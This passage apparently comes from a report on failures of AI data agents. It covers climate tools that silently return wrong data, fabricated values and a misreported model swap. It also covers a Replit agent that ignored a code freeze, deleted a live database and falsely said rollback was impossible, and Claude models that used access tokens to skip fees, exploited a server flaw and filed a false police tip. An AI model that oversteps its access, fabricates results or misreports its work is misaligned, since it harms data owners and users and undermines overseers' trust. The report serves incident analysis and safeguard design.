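The risk-analysis system needed to report daily measures, such as the number of days with dangerous humid heat. Its data contained only monthly averages, but its report made claims about daily conditions anyway. The system now checks whether the necessary table exists and records the measure as unavailable if the table is missing.

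### Real data from the wrong time or place

CMIP-Forge caches downloaded files for reuse. It labelled one set of files by variable, years and area, but not by month. After one task saved data for June to August, another task requested all twelve months and received the same file. The message confirming the match did not mention months, so nothing the agent read revealed the problem. The summer data then became the observational baseline for comparing several climate models.

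For example, if a region averages 18°C from June to August and 8°C over the whole year, a model that simulated the annual average perfectly would appear 10 degrees too cold compared with the summer average. A developer eventually spotted the pattern of mismatched files.

The risk-analysis system had two related faults. In the first, a cache rounded coordinates to one decimal place, so two nearby regions could share a file. The second got past a guardrail that checked whether a request began within the available period but not whether it ended there. If a request ran into the future, the tool returned a shortened series, reported success with high confidence and saved the file as if it covered the full period requested.

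Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that every data delivery include a machine-readable list of what the agent requested, what it received and what was missing. Software could then automatically compare what was requested with what was received, without relying on the word "successful".

In another CMIP-Forge error, an analysis used different climate models from the ones it reported. A first session selected ten models for a regional study, including three high-resolution versions chosen because they capture the region's mountains. A follow-up session used the standard versions of those three but still presented the result as "the ten selected models". Its footnotes listed smaller substitutions but not this one. Someone found the error by comparing the two sessions' records.

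Two of ClimSight's errors involved coordinates. Maps can number longitudes from −180 to 180 or from 0 to 360. Denver, for example, lies at about −105 in the first system and 255 in the second. When a user's longitude was negative, ClimSight looked for the closest value on a 0–360 grid, which was always 0. For Denver, it would have returned temperatures from near the east coast of Spain. The error affected queries for the entire Western Hemisphere for about 14 months, and the temperatures looked plausible.

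In the second error, which lasted more than two years, a query for local species passed latitude and longitude in the wrong order. For Berlin, this would give a point in the sea between Yemen and Somalia. When someone asked about an inland garden, the species list included a deep-sea fish, and the language model generated the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". Casual review repeatedly missed such wrong answers until someone inspected the code.

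### Software mistakes that the agent hid

At least six of the 28 incidents began as defects in ordinary software rather than in a language model: the broken literature search, the two cache errors, the incomplete date check and the two coordinate errors. The model's fluent answers made these defects harder to notice.

The agent was more to blame for some errors than for others. It had no way to detect that the summer file lacked nine months, and a more capable model would also have accepted the file. But the deep-sea fish was a visible sign that something was wrong, and the model explained it away. A more capable model might have flagged it.

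Ordinary software tests could catch both defects. A developer could request data for all twelve months straight after a summer request, or look up species for a city and check that they live on land. But the agent may produce random numbers or invent citations in any session, so software has to check its code and output every time.

Some faults are in the source data. In one climate model's rainfall files, the stated unit does not match the numbers. The developers' code still contains two earlier interpretations that contradict each other, and only a comment in the code explains the conversion they now use. In another dataset, total rainfall appears under several names and in two units. Agents still get this wrong, even though the tool's documentation warns about it in four places.

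### How people found the failures

Twelve of the 28 entries explicitly state how someone detected the incident.

| Method of detection | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs or past sessions | 3 | The swap of three high-resolution models |
| Inspecting code or noticing a pattern of errors | 3 | The reversed coordinates |
| Scoring answers to test questions | 3 | Datasets from the wrong ocean |
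| Auditing the system for weaknesses | 2 | Two regions sharing one file |
| Reading the final answer | 1 | Data invented after the billing page |

None of these 12 entries lists an automatic alert as the means of detection, and only one lists a person reading the final answer. Alerts may still work, because an error that an alert stops early is less likely to become an incident worth recording. The entries also suggest that users' complaints are a poor way to find silent failures, since most of the detections required access to code, logs or known answers that an ordinary user would not have.

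Test questions revealed all three of PANGAEA-GPT's incidents. In one, a request for underwater sound recordings from the Pacific returned 28 datasets, 26 of them from the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. In another, a request for ocean measurements from 2019 returned good data, but from 2006. Software could catch both errors if every dataset listed its location and dates in a standard form.

Six entries describe a check or rule that the developers adopted in response.

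| Failure | What the developers adopted |
|---|---|
| Invented names for climate models | Software compares each name with the archive's current list |
| Random numbers in place of simulation output | Software stops the code before it runs |
| Invented citations | Software compares each DOI with the sources the agent retrieved |
| Made-up climate data that cited real datasets | A tool that cannot reach its source must return an explicit failure |
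| Repeated downloads with no analysis | A run fails if the agent retrieves data three or more times and calculates nothing |
| Claims about daily conditions from monthly data | Software first checks that the necessary table exists |

Kuznetsov and colleagues report only one rule in the catalogue as having fired, the random-number rule, although the citation check has also caught fabricated DOIs. Other rules may have fired unrecorded. The risk-analysis system's developers also wrote 37 tests to catch past fabrications if they recur.

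Five of the six responses concern what agents or their tools produce when data are missing or unknown. The sixth concerns an agent that downloaded data without analysing it. None of the entries on the six software defects describes a new check, and the error that let two regions share a file had still not been fixed when the catalogue was published.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had been working with the agent for nine days. The database held executives' contact details for a web app, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive.

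Lemkin directed the agent through conversation, but it could change live data without approval. The main guardrail was a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes. Tom's Hardware quotes a later message from the agent stating that it had violated explicit instructions during the freeze.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, the honest answer would have been that it did not know. Such a false claim after an error can do further harm, because a user who believes it may give up on data that still exist.

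The agent's own explanations are poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can generate a plausible story whatever the cause was. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of the disaster 95 out of 100.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. It also developed a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. The separation is the strongest of these changes because, unlike the code freeze, it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

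The case also shows how mistakes enter incident records. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, though it also quotes the chief executive as saying that Replit had backups. A count of permanent data losses based on such records would be wrong.

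### Ways around restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Several began with an ordinary attempt to get data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises the main examples.

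| Model | Obstacle or setting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A state agency charged a fee for access to its database | Took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A local government offered property data through an online map | Found access tokens in the map's settings and sent requests directly to the server |
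| Claude Mythos Preview | It could not reach a university's online tool for a scientific analysis | Exploited a software flaw to run commands on the university's server |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A test required it to invent and perform tasks on random web pages | Submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder |

In the first case, Claude was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and obtained data in a way that the agency did not allow. The figures may have been accurate, and the token worked, so neither an accuracy check nor the database's access control would have revealed the problem. A reader of the finished statistics would have had no reason to suspect it either.

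Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The climate agent that reached a billing page could also have stopped, but it invented the data, while Claude Mythos 5 found a way to get real data without paying. A check for invented values would catch only the first case. Preventing the second would require a rule that limits which servers the agent may contact and with which credentials.

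In the police tip incident, by contrast, no person chose the page or the task, so in this narrow respect the test resembled L4 on the autonomy scale. Claude's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

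Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but the model still submitted a false statement to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the statement until Anthropic told them, and then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The website's spam filter, rather than any safeguard of Anthropic's, therefore kept the statement from reaching them.

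Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline and built software that blocked every case in the report. Blocking those cases is a weak test of the software, because Anthropic already knew about them. Cutting off live access gives stronger protection, but a data agent that collects current figures from the web needs that access. Such an agent could be allowed to read pages but not to submit forms.

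Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated its own products and did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Still, Anthropic has little reason to invent cases that embarrass it, so its report is good evidence that the incidents happened.

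### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it. Most of the cases in the report came from a transcript review that began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity tests and looked for serious incidents, then later turned to milder ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a review can miss cases. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident among them,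 from January.

The next search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software first selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which would take a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to measure how many others the search would miss. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might share some blind spots with the models it reviewed.

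A company looking for false data would need to search its transcripts differently. Nearly every run of an agent that collects waiting times contains web addresses, so the first stage would select almost everything. A better filter would select runs in which a tool call failed or returned empty fields but the answer that followed still contained a number. This would catch the run with Eastmere's 41 days but not the runs that used the June–August file, where every call succeeded and the data were real.
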